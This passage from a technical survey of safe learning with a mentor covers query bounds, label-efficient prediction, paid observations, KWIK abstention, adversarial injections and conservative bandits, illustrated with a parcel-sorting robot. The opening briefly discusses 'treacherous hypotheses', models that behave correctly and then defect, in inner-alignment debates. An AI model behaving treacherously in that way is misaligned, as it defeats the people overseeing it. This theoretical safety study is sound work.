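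In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy estimates that the robot asks on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. At first each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later ones eliminate at least one hypothesis each. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 1,000 questions, compared with up to a million if the robot asked at every disagreement. Christiano's hard case still applies once only the correct hypothesis and the treacherous ones remain. So when mentors never act at random, no cautious algorithm can improve much on ε/δ questions in the worst case, unless further assumptions limit how treacherous hypotheses behave.

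Christiano accepted that this settled the question for such mentors, and expected that mentors who act at random would require on the order of (ε/δ)² questions, or a million in the example. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over, because an agent whose probability of error shrinks towards zero can still make infinitely many errors.

Christiano also raised a concern about inference, the computation behind each prediction. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and an efficient system would probably run just that one most of the time. Kosoy's rule must run many hypotheses at once, which multiplies the computation for every prediction by about ε/δ. With a ratio of 1,000, the robot would need about a thousand times the computing power at every step, including the steps on which it asks nothing. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms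 could probably track several plausible hypotheses, but had only ideas for how to build such an algorithm.

### When the predictor is only approximately right

Any real agent would replace the ideal Bayesian predictor with a trained approximation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that this can bring back the factor 1/w even where the ideal agent's error bound contains only its logarithm. In a world whose program has 20 bits, the exact predictor's total squared error is at most about 14, however long it runs. If training leaves an average excess error of 0.001 bits per episode, and the robot visits some branch of events ten times as often as the training data did, the extra error in a long enough episode can be of order 0.001 × 10 × 2^20, or about 10,000. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable worlds incur a penalty of this order, so no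 better proof can remove it.

Golden Handcuffs is especially sensitive to such errors because its values range from −L to 1. With L = 2^20, Suwandi's bound guarantees an error below 1 in a plan's value only if the excess training error, multiplied by the ratio of visits, is below about 3 × 10^(−12) bits. A designer can raise the override threshold so that the approximate agent never misses a deferral the ideal agent would have made, but the approximate agent will then defer more often. Suwandi also constructs a case in which the approximate agent makes the same override decisions as the ideal agent and still fails to avoid the event.

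## How many questions are needed when mistakes can be repaired?

A robot with a mentor asks some questions to avoid permanent mistakes and others only to learn which actions give the most reward. To count the second kind, suppose there are no traps. A wrong action then loses at most one step's reward and doesn't affect later steps.

The parcel robot now has to guess whether each parcel is fragile. It has a list of N = 100 sorting rules, each of which guesses for every parcel. The robot finds out whether its guess was right only if it asks the mentor afterwards, and the mentor will answer about m times in T steps. Regret is the number of errors the robot makes minus the number the best single rule would have made. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on regret for this problem.

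### A fixed budget of answers

The textbook version of the algorithm, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), uses a weighted list of rules and random spot checks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm for avoiding catastrophe uses both too, but in the textbook version the robot always acts before it asks. It asks with probability m/T at each step. After an answer, it multiplies the weight of every rule that guessed wrong by e^(−ηT/m), where η is a learning rate.

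The robot asks at random because an opponent who knew when it would ask could make the other steps as misleading as possible. The factor T/m compensates for the errors the robot never hears about, so each rule's recorded errors match its true errors on average.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. This sum is never below the weight of the best rule, and it shrinks in proportion to the robot's own recorded errors. Comparing the two shows that regret is at most ln N/η + ηT²/(2m). The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which rule is best, and the second comes from the noise in a small sample of answers. The best choice of η makes them equal, which gives

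regret ≤ T · √(2 ln N / m)

Over a million steps, the regret bound is about 30,300 errors if the agent gets 10,000 answers, and 3,030 if it gets an answer at every step. Asking a hundredth as many questions therefore makes the bound ten times larger.

The lower bound comes from a case with two rules, one that always guesses "fragile" and one that never does. Every parcel has the same probability of being fragile, either 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b, and the robot does not know which. If b is 1/(4√m), then after m answers the robot guesses by the wrong rule at least 28 percent of the time, however it chooses when to ask. Each of these guesses adds 2b to its expected errors, so its regret over T parcels is at least 0.14 · T/√m. With 10,000 answers, the robot cannot reliably tell 50.25 percent from 49.75 percent, and over a million parcels it makes on average at least 1,400 more errors than the better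 rule.

The factor √(ln N) is also unavoidable. Suppose there are six kinds of parcel, each with its own unknown bias, and 64 rules, one for each combination of guesses. The robot must divide its answers among six separate problems, so it learns less about each. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use this argument to prove a lower bound of about 0.038 · T · √(log₂ N / m), which matches the upper bound except for the constant.

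The average loss per step depends on the number of answers, m, but not on the number of steps, T. With 10,000 answers, it is at most about 0.03 whether the robot runs for a million steps or a billion. By contrast, a robot that has to avoid catastrophe with an unrestricted mentor must keep asking on a fixed share of its steps. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the average loss goes to zero as T grows even if the number of questions grows only slightly faster than log T. But with 86 questions (about log₂ T · log₂ log₂ T) over a million steps, the bound still allows an average loss of 0.33.

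These bounds are averages over the robot's random choices. A guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability is much weaker, and for 10,000 answers the textbook's formula gives about 223,000 errors instead of 30,300. Some problems are easier than the worst case. If one of the 100 rules never makes a mistake, regret is of order T ln(NT)/m, or about 1,800 with 10,000 answers. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives lower bounds that also shrink when losses vary little, but its upper and lower bounds do not match.

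### Paying for each answer

A designer who can weigh the mentor's time against errors does not have to fix the number of questions in advance. If each answer counts as c errors, the total loss from asking m questions is cm plus the regret from wrong guesses. In the table, m is the value that minimizes this total, calculated from the upper bound for 100 rules and a million steps.

| Price of an answer | Answers bought | Paid for answers | Regret from wrong guesses | Total |
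|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 3,030 | 3,030 |
| 0.01 | 284,000 | 2,840 | 5,690 | 8,530 |
| 0.1 | 61,300 | 6,130 | 12,300 | 18,400 |
| 1 | 13,200 | 13,200 | 26,400 | 39,600 |

When the price c is fixed and positive and the run is long enough, the total grows like c^(1/3) · T^(2/3) instead of √T. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues proved this rate in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) for a robot that chooses among N actions and can pay c to see the reward of any action, including those it did not take. Their bound is of order (cN ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus a term of order √(T ln N) that remains when observations are free. The bound holds even if an opponent picks the rewards, and they show that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

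*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar lower bound for rewards drawn from fixed distributions. Suppose two delivery routes differ by Δ in average reward, and each observation costs c. After n observations, the robot's chance of making any particular decision differs by at most about Δ√n between the case where the first route is better and the case where the second is. The robot therefore needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell the cases apart, at a total cost of c/Δ². If it does not buy them, it often commits to the wrong route and loses on the order of ΔT over T steps. The hardest gap is the one where these two losses are equal, which is Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). With c = 1 and a million steps, Δ is 0.01, and the robot loses on the order of 10,000 either way.

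In an ordinary bandit problem, the robot sees the reward of whatever route it takes. Each observation then adds to regret only the Δ lost by taking the worse route, so 1/Δ² observations add about 1/Δ. This equals ΔT when Δ is 1/√T, which gives regret of about 1,000. The higher rate arises because a robot penalized for observations incurs the penalty even when it is already on the best route.

It is also rational for the learner to leave differences between routes unresolved when they are too small to justify the mentor's time. One of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms stops asking once the largest plausible difference between its chosen route and any other falls below (8c log(2AT/δ)/T)^(1/3), where A is the number of routes and δ is the allowed probability of error. For four routes, a million steps, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.053 per step.

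### Ask first, then stop

If average rewards never change, the robot can ask all its questions at the start. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that its expected regret, including payments, is then no higher than if it had spread its questions over the run. A second robot can simulate any strategy that spreads its questions out, and carry out only the steps on which that strategy would have asked. It then picks at random one of the actions the strategy would have taken without asking, and repeats that action until the end.

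The proof assumes that the steps can be reordered, so it fails if the building is renovated halfway through the run. A robot that has stopped asking questions would never detect the change. The label-efficient algorithm avoids this problem by asking questions at random. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but only relative to the best single rule for the whole run.

For a fixed gap Δ between routes, Schur and colleagues show that total cost grows with the logarithm of T rather than a power of T. But with two routes, a gap of 0.1 and a price of 1 per observation, the main term of their lower bound is 21 times as large as with free observations. Most of that term comes from paying full price to observe each route about 1/Δ² = 100 times, up to a constant, for each unit of log T.

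The cost also rises with the variety of parcels. If there are d unrelated kinds, each with its own best route, the robot faces d separate problems of T/d steps. Their costs add up to (cAd)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) shows to be optimal up to logarithmic factors. A thousand kinds of parcel therefore cost ten times as much as one. Similarity between actions lowers the cost. In Schur and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm that inferred the value of expensive actions from cheap, similar ones had almost constant costs as the price of the most expensive observations rose.

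### An answer before acting is worth more

So far the robot has asked after acting. If a mentor names the best action beforehand, the robot also avoids a mistake on that step. Each answer can save at most one step's reward, but *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) shows that together the answers can divide regret by a factor that grows with the number of answers.

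This is because regret compares the robot with the best fixed action. Suppose the ramp and the lift are each best on half of all days. On days when the mentor names the better route, the robot does better on average than if it always took the same one, which makes up for earlier losses. If one route is best nearly every day, queries recover little, but the robot learns faster which route that is. Russo and colleagues combine these two effects and find that k queries reduce regret to order T/k if the robot sees the rewards of all actions after every step and k is above √T.

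*Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) settles the case where the robot sees only the reward of the action it took. The table compares the cases for 100,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| When the mentor answers | What else the robot sees | Regret of order |
|---|---|---|
| After the action | Nothing | 3,160 |
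| Before the action | All rewards, but only on steps when it asks | 100 |
| Before the action | All rewards on every step | 10 |
| Before the action | Its own reward; actions' rewards are independent | 10 |
| Before the action | Its own reward; actions' rewards may be correlated | 949 |

With correlated rewards, 100,000 perfect answers barely help, since a robot that never asked would have regret of order 1,000. In Bacchiocchi and colleagues' example, each of two routes is best on half of all days, but one does slightly better than the other on its bad days. The mentor tells the robot which route is best today, but the answers look the same whichever route is better on average. The robot can learn which is better on average only by taking a route without help and sometimes being wrong.

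### Rewards that nobody can observe

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards, for example because a sensor is broken or no one is available to judge the result. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act in an MDP but see their rewards only some of the time. Their algorithm explores partly to make sure it observes every reward it can. They prove the first bound for this setting on how much data an agent needs, and show that their algorithm approaches a minimax-optimal policy, which is the policy that does best if the unobservable rewards are as low as they could be.

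An example shows why they do not promise the optimal policy. Suppose a robot can move freely between a corridor, where it gets a reward of 0.5 per step, and a storeroom, where the reward is either 0 or 1 per step but the robot can never see it. Its observations are the same in both cases, so it spends the same expected share p of its time in the storeroom. Over T steps, its expected regret is 0.5pT if the storeroom reward is 0 and 0.5(1 − p)T if it is 1. At least one of these is 0.25T or more, which is 250,000 over a million steps. Regret can therefore grow linearly even though every move is reversible. The minimax-optimal policy stays in the corridor, which guarantees 0.5 per step but gives up half the available reward if the storeroom reward is 1.

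### When a handful of questions is enough

In other problems, structure means that the robot needs very little help from the mentor. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL*, Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) consider episodes of H steps with any number of states. They assume that the value of following the mentor from a state (the total reward still to come) is a weighted sum of d known features of that state, with unknown weights. The robot can ask what the mentor would do in its current state, and after each move it can return to the state it just left.

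Their algorithm, DELPHI, looks for the weights by guessing and checking:

1. Among all weights that fit the expert's answers so far, choose those that predict the highest value at the start.
2. Run several episodes. In each state, try out every action repeatedly and look for one whose reward and next state agree with the predicted values.
3. If no action agrees, ask what the expert would do. That action must agree with the true weights, so it gives a new equation for them. Return to step 1.
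4. If every state in these episodes has an action that agrees, stop. The predicted value is then accurate, and since it was the most optimistic guess, the policy is about as good as the expert's.

With exact measurements, the robot asks at most d + 1 questions, because each one yields an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones and there are only d + 1 dimensions. With noisy measurements, it asks on the order of d · log(B/ε) questions regardless of H, where B bounds the size of the weights and ε is the allowed shortfall. Earlier methods that learn from an interactive expert need a number of questions at least proportional to both H and 1/ε.

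Without an expert, some problems of this kind need exponentially many samples in d or H. DELPHI needs on the order of d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ samples, which is polynomial but still very large. With ten features, four actions, H = 20, B = 20 and ε = 1, the robot asks about 30 questions but takes 2 × 10^14 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. At one step per second, that is about six million years. The result is useful mainly where steps take little time and human attention is scarce, as in a fast simulator. The finished policy must also be able to go back a step, because it tries each action before choosing one.

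Amortila and colleagues prove that any learner with a polynomial amount of exploration needs at least on the order of √d questions, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. The true requirement is therefore known only to lie between order √d and order d, or roughly between 100 and 10,000 questions for 10,000 features. If the expert's policy is linear in the features but its value is not, the lower bound rises to order d.

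### Learning whom to ask

A robot may also have to learn which experts are worth consulting. In online learning to defer, a system receives cases one at a time and either makes a prediction itself or pays an expert for one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available experts and their reliability to change over time. The system finds out only whether the prediction it used was correct.

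The paper compares the system with the best fixed linear rule, which scores every label and every available expert and picks the highest score. The bound on regret is of order N^(3/2) · T^(2/3), where N is the number of labels plus the number of experts and T is the number of cases. It improves to order √T under the paper's "concentrated-score" condition. With ten labels, five experts, a million cases and the paper's size parameters set to 1, the two bounds are about 591,000 and 61,500, ignoring constants. Regret cannot exceed a million here, so the first bound guarantees little for this number of cases.

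The system cannot minimise its errors directly, so it minimises a smoother substitute. Both bounds assume that a small excess in the substitute implies a proportionally small excess in errors, and that a single linear rule can minimise the substitute on every case at once. On some cases, the system must also choose at random among all labels and available experts, because it gets no feedback on options it does not try. That may be acceptable for sorting parcels, but in medical diagnosis, which Dang and colleagues use as an example, it would mean occasionally giving a patient a random diagnosis.

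*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the system correct an expert's answer before using it. Suppose a weather forecaster is always 3 degrees too high, with random errors of about 1 degree on top. The average squared error is 10, but subtracting 3 degrees reduces it to 1. If the system's own forecast has a squared error of 4 and the fee for asking is 1, the forecaster is worth paying only after the system has learned the correction. A system that stopped asking because the early answers weren't worth the fee would never learn it. The paper's algorithm evaluates each expert with an allowance for corrections it hasn't finished learning, which keeps regret to order √T · log(T + 1), or about 13,800 over a million steps if we ignore constants.

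The bound compares the system with an oracle that knows the probability of every outcome and of every expert's answer. The oracle can choose a different expert and correction in each situation, but like the system, it must choose both before it sees the answer. The system learns the true outcome after every step, even when it asks nobody, so it gets much more feedback than in Dang and colleagues' setting. The bound also assumes that a fixed linear model describes the best corrections, that expected losses are linear in known features, and that asking an expert doesn't change the outcome. The last assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts but not for a mentor who takes over the controls.

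Neither bound limits how often the system asks, because both add errors and fees into a single score. If an expert is worth the fee on every case, the best policy consults that expert every time, and a system that does the same has zero regret.

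## What does it cost to say "I don't know" instead of guessing?

Some wrong guesses by a parcel-sorting robot are acceptable if someone corrects them later. A designer who wants no wrong guesses can require the robot to answer only when it is sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this requirement into a formal model called KWIK learning, named after the paper.

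In KWIK learning, an opponent picks the true rule from a known hypothesis class and presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts or abstains. The run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the chance of failure must stay below δ. After an abstention, the learner observes the answer, possibly with noise. The learner is judged by how many times it abstains, and that number must have a fixed upper limit however long the run lasts. For example, to learn how often a door sticks to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, a KWIK learner abstains 185 times.

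Abstaining can also prevent losses. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent knows the features of every road but not what each feature costs. It takes the middle of three routes, observes a total cost of 13, and estimates feature costs that fit this total. Under these estimates the other two routes would each cost 14, so it stays on the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner recognizes that the costs it has observed do not determine the cost of one stretch of the top route. It treats that stretch as unknown, tries it and finds the cheaper route.

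### A million abstentions to avoid one mistake

Suppose every parcel has a 20-digit binary code, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible codes means "take this to the security desk". A learner that guesses "no" until it is corrected makes one mistake, when the special code turns up, and then knows the rule. A KWIK learner cannot guess "no" for a code it has never seen, because that code might be the special one. If the opponent presents the special code last, the learner says "I don't know" 1,048,575 times.

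The gap arises because a "no" eliminates only one of a million hypotheses. The guessing learner gets all of these cases right, while the KWIK learner has to abstain on each of them.

The same thing happens with more natural rules. Li and colleagues consider conjunctions, such as "fragile if it is glass and heavy and unwrapped". With n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For example, with 40 features arranged in 20 pairs, the opponent can show only parcels that have exactly one feature from each pair. There are 2^20 such parcels, and each satisfies a conjunction that none of the others does. The KWIK learner therefore faces the security-desk problem again and may abstain over a million times, while the learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes.

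For yes-or-no questions, a learner that guesses never needs to make more mistakes than a KWIK learner needs abstentions. If a KWIK learner guesses whenever it would have abstained, it makes at most as many mistakes as its limit on abstentions.

### What one permitted mistake buys

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), the learner may make up to k mistakes and sees the right answer after every step. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses.

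If the learner is not allowed to make any mistakes, it predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with 1,000 hypotheses it abstains at most 999 times. If it never abstains, it follows the majority, and each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 9.97, so it makes at most 9 mistakes.

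With one mistake allowed, the learner can follow a large majority of the hypotheses and abstain when the vote is closer. Sayedi and colleagues first had the learner abstain when at least √1,000, or about 32, hypotheses dissent. Each abstention before the mistake then eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, and fewer than 32 remain after the mistake, so the learner abstains at most about 63 times.

Lowering the line during the run reduces the total to √(2 × 1,000), or about 45. If the learner has *a* abstentions left when it makes its one mistake, it can finish safely only if at most *a* + 1 hypotheses remain. It therefore follows the majority when at most *a* + 1 hypotheses dissent, and otherwise abstains, which eliminates at least *a* + 2. Starting with 43 abstentions, it eliminates at least 45 hypotheses with the first, 44 with the second and so on, which is enough to cover all 1,000. Sayedi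 and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to test each floor in turn, but a spare egg lets you skip floors.

The table extends the exact count to other values of k, for a learner that does not randomise.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 |
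| 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 |

These numbers are tight for threshold rules, such as "use the lift above weight a" with 1,000 possible values of a, because the opponent can always choose a weight that splits the remaining hypotheses in the proportion worst for the learner. Sayedi and colleagues show that the figure of 999 is also tight for any class where, in every group of two or more hypotheses, some input makes exactly one disagree with all the others. A security-desk problem with 1,000 codes meets this condition, but permitting one mistake there reduces the abstentions to 0 instead of 43.

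In other classes, a learner can avoid all mistakes with very few abstentions. Suppose there are ten kinds of parcel, each with its own unrelated yes-or-no answer, which makes 1,024 hypotheses. The learner then needs at most ten abstentions to make no mistakes, and each mistake it is allowed reduces that number by only one.

For threshold rules, allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions by 956, and allowing a second reduces it by another 27. Nearly all the abstentions therefore come from requiring zero errors, and a learner that merely prefers abstaining to guessing avoids most of them. This doesn't help if a single error is fatal, as in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's example of a narrow interval of loads that the robot has not yet found.

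Counting hypotheses is impractical when there are 2^100 of them. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method for rules of the form "fragile if it has any of these features". If a parcel has no feature that the learner already knows makes it fragile, the learner predicts "fragile" when at least two of the parcel's features are still undecided and abstains when only one is. Each mistake settles at least two features and each abstention settles one. With 100 features, twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions is therefore at most 100. A learner that always guesses may make 100 mistakes, and one that must never be wrong could have to abstain about 10^15 times.

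Requiring zero errors can force a learner to abstain often, even if no opponent chooses the inputs. When inputs arrive at random, a learner can still learn a single threshold with no mistakes and few abstentions, as the robot with a threshold mentor did. But Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that for rules that use the lift only within some interval, a learner that makes no mistakes cannot keep its abstentions sublinear under every distribution. If the learner may make a few mistakes, its abstentions only need to grow logarithmically. For rules with up to m intervals, Goel and colleagues give a simple strategy that makes at most 2m mistakes and abstains about 2m ln T times.

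### When abstaining costs less than a coin flip

Abstaining can also make learning cheaper. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, return to the robot with a list of N sorting rules, none of which need be perfect. A wrong guess costs 1, an abstention costs c, and the robot sees the right answer either way. If c is below 1/2, its expected regret against the best rule is at most

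ln N / (2(1 − 2c))

This bound does not depend on T. With 100 rules and c = 0.49, it is 115. Without the option to abstain, the corresponding bound is √(T ln N / 2), which is about 1,500 for a million steps and 15,000 for a hundred million.

The robot weights its rules as in label-efficient prediction. If a share p of the weight supports the more popular answer, the robot abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise gives that answer. When the weights are evenly split, it always abstains, for a loss of 0.49, compared with an average loss of 0.5 for a coin flip.

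That small saving is enough because it occurs on the steps where the rules disagree, which are the only steps where overreacting to chance does harm. A learner that reweights its rules quickly soon finds a good one, but it also overreacts. An ordinary learner has to limit the harm by reweighting more slowly the longer it will run, which leads to regret of order √T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that the saving from abstaining covers the harm if the learning rate is at most 2(1 − 2c). The robot can then keep the same learning rate for any horizon, and the only remaining regret comes from finding the best rule.

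They also prove a lower bound of the same order for c between 1/4 and 1/2, so the dependence on N and c is unavoidable in that range. The robot must randomise, because an opponent can force any deterministic learner to incur regret of at least cT/2.

The robot can have low regret and still abstain on most steps. Suppose one rule always predicts "fragile", the other never does, and fragile and sturdy parcels alternate. With c = 0.49, the weights stay almost even, and the robot abstains on about 99 percent of steps. Its regret is still negative, because the better rule is wrong half the time and cannot abstain. Neu and Zhivotovskiy contrast this setting with earlier work in which the rules can also abstain and the learner does not see the answer when it abstains. They do not know whether the known guarantees for that setting, which are only of order √T, can be improved.

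### Inputs planted by an opponent

A KWIK learner treats every input as if an opponent might have chosen it. In practice, most inputs may be ordinary and only a few strange. Goel and colleagues model this case as a stream of random inputs from a fixed distribution, into which an opponent can insert any number of others. The labels are always correct, but the learner isn't told which inputs the opponent inserted. Every mistake counts against the learner, while an abstention counts only if the input was drawn from the distribution.

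If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, their algorithm makes at most about d² ln T mistakes and 6d false abstentions on average, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of steps. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the mistake bound to order d ln T and the false-abstention bound to 2. For d = 10 and a million steps, the bounds fall from about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions to 480 and 2.

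Both algorithms measure how much the learner still has to find out. Let ρₖ be the probability that the remaining hypotheses allow every possible combination of answers for k random genuine inputs. Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one score,

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

and the learner then proceeds as follows:

1. For each new input, it works out what Θ would become if the answer were yes and if it were no.
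2. If both values are above three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it predicts the answer with the larger value. If that is wrong, Θ falls by at least a quarter.

Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). A genuine input rarely leads to an abstention, because both values can be high only if the input belongs to many of the undecided groups of k + 1 inputs, and these groups already have β times the weight of groups of k in Θ. The probability that a genuine input leads to an abstention is at most 2/β, so setting β = T gives at most two false abstentions on average over the whole run.

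Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) note that estimating the 2023 algorithm's probabilities by plain sampling would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. They also prove that a learner without knowledge of the distribution makes on the order of √T errors of the two kinds combined, even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

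Their example is a tree with a hidden path from the root, where the right answer is "yes" for points on the path and "no" for all others. A million steps are divided into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the learner sees the branches leading from one point on the path, and only one branch in 1,000 continues it. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, and the opponent planted the rest. If the learner abstains, the abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. If it answers "no" for a branch it has not seen, it is wrong with a probability of the same order. Either way, the total number of errors is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the genuine block.

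*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves a lower bound with explicit constants. Over a million steps, it implies that every learner that doesn't know the distribution makes, on average, at least 125 mistakes or 125 false abstentions on some problem of VC dimension 1. A learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes and 2 false abstentions. The paper also gives the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension, with both kinds of error of order T^(3/4) over T steps.

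Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap for opponents who fix the planted inputs in advance. Their algorithm makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) false abstentions, for any α the designer chooses from 0 up to 1, and they prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, setting the two equal makes each √(dT), or about 3,200 for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 steps. Hiding the answer after each abstention adds only a term of order d log³ T, because a variant of the algorithm learns from its mistakes alone.

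The known bounds are weaker if the opponent can react to the learner. Blanchard and colleagues' bound requires an extra condition on the class, which linear rules meet. For linear rules with two features, it exceeds a million errors at a million steps. Edelman and Goel's bound for the same rules grows faster with the number of steps T, as T^(2/3), but at a million steps it is only about 10,000 errors, ignoring constants and logarithms.

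None of these bounds limits the total number of abstentions. If the opponent plants 500,000 of a million inputs, the robot may abstain on all of them without penalty, although someone still has to deal with each parcel.

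## How much reward does staying safe during learning cost?

A robot often has a better fallback than abstaining, such as the delivery round the building already uses, which may be slow but has a good safety record. A learning robot can return to that round whenever an experiment looks too risky. It can also track a safety cost that it observes at each step, such as how close it passes to people. Either kind of prior knowledge avoids the two-door problem, and theorists have worked out how much reward the robot still gives up, or how much more data it needs, because of the remaining caution.

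### A budget for experiments

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. In their model, an agent chooses at each step between a default action with average reward μ₀ and K alternatives with unknown average rewards. After every step t, the agent's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t.

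Suppose the robot's usual route earns 0.5 per step on average. Of four other routes, one earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. Wu and colleagues use these averages in their simulations. With α = 0.1, the robot's average must never fall below 0.45, so each step on the usual route adds 0.05 to a budget and each step on a worse route takes 0.05 away.

The robot doesn't know these averages, so it has to assume the worst about a new route. Under the Conservative UCB algorithm, it finds the route that ordinary UCB would take and computes the lowest plausible budget after taking it. If that budget is not negative, the robot takes the route. Otherwise it takes the usual one. An untried route might earn nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45, so the robot takes the usual route nine times before its first experiment.

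Over T steps, the regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(KT) + K/(αμ₀)

apart from logarithms. The first term is the regret of a bandit learner without the constraint, and the second is the cost of caution. To find out that a route is worse than the best one by Δ, the robot has to try it about 1/Δ² times, which uses up at most about 1/Δ of the budget. Earning that back takes 1/(Δαμ₀) steps on the usual route. Each of those steps loses the difference between the usual route and the best one. If that difference is also about Δ, the loss per alternative is about 1/(αμ₀), however large or small Δ is.

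In the example, the first term is 2,000 over a million steps, and the second is 80. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, builds up a reserve of reward before it experiments. To cover a possible regret of 2,000, it has to take the usual route for the first 40,000 steps. Those steps give up 4,000 in reward here, and could give up far more if one of the alternatives were much better.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot here. If we include them and accept a 10 percent chance of failure, the guarantee for the four routes limits regret to about 32,500 over a million steps, of which 27,100 comes from the constraint. That is still less than the 100,000 the robot would lose by never leaving its usual route.

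### Why the penalty is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm that satisfies the constraint has worst-case regret of at least

max{K/(51.5αμ₀), √(KT)/7.2}

so Conservative UCB is optimal up to constants and logarithms. The argument for the first term compares the price of information with the budget. Suppose all K alternatives are worse than the usual route by Δ, except that one of them may be better by Δ. Checking them all costs about K/Δ if none is better. The constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀T over the run, so the robot can't afford the check if Δ is below about K/(αμ₀T). It will then miss a better route if there is one, and lose Δ per step. Over T steps that comes to about K/(αμ₀), because T cancels out.

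With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and a million steps, the first term is larger only if α is below about 0.0006. A robot allowed to lose 10 percent of its usual reward therefore has the same lower bound as one with no constraint.

The proof uses only the total at the end of the run, so enforcing the limit at every step doesn't raise the worst-case order of regret compared with enforcing it only at the end. The timing did make a difference in the simulations. An algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS did very well because it has to meet the limit only at the last step and could experiment early.

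If the robot doesn't know what its usual route earns, the order of regret stays the same and a constant in the penalty rises from 6 to 7. If an opponent chooses the rewards of the alternatives, the known penalty grows to order K/(αμ₀)², which is 1,600 in the example instead of 80. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this problem is harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis would reduce the penalty.

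### From routes to policies

The budget is harder to apply in an MDP, because the robot's past choices affect where it is now. If an experiment has taken it to the far end of the basement, switching back to its usual round earns no reward until it gets back upstairs. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point, and adds that a learner can't guarantee it will never fall behind the baseline, so some tolerance is necessary.

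The additive penalty does carry over when the robot works in episodes. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) reports a 2022 result for an algorithm called Budget-Exploration. Its extra regret is of order

H³SAΔ₀/(τ(τ + Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the baseline's shortfall per episode and τ is the loss per episode that the designer tolerates. For the parcel robot with eight states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, suppose the baseline falls short by 4 and the designer tolerates a loss of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra regret is about 205,000. Ordinary learning has regret of about 506,000 over a million episodes, and following the baseline throughout would lose 4 million. The extra regret does not grow with the number of episodes, and it disappears if the baseline is already optimal.

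### Small violations or none

Conservative learning limits lost reward, while a constrained MDP limits a separate safety cost. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most a limit b. The margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, is the gap between b and the cost of the safest policy. If b is 30 and the safest policy has a cost of 20, the margin is 10.

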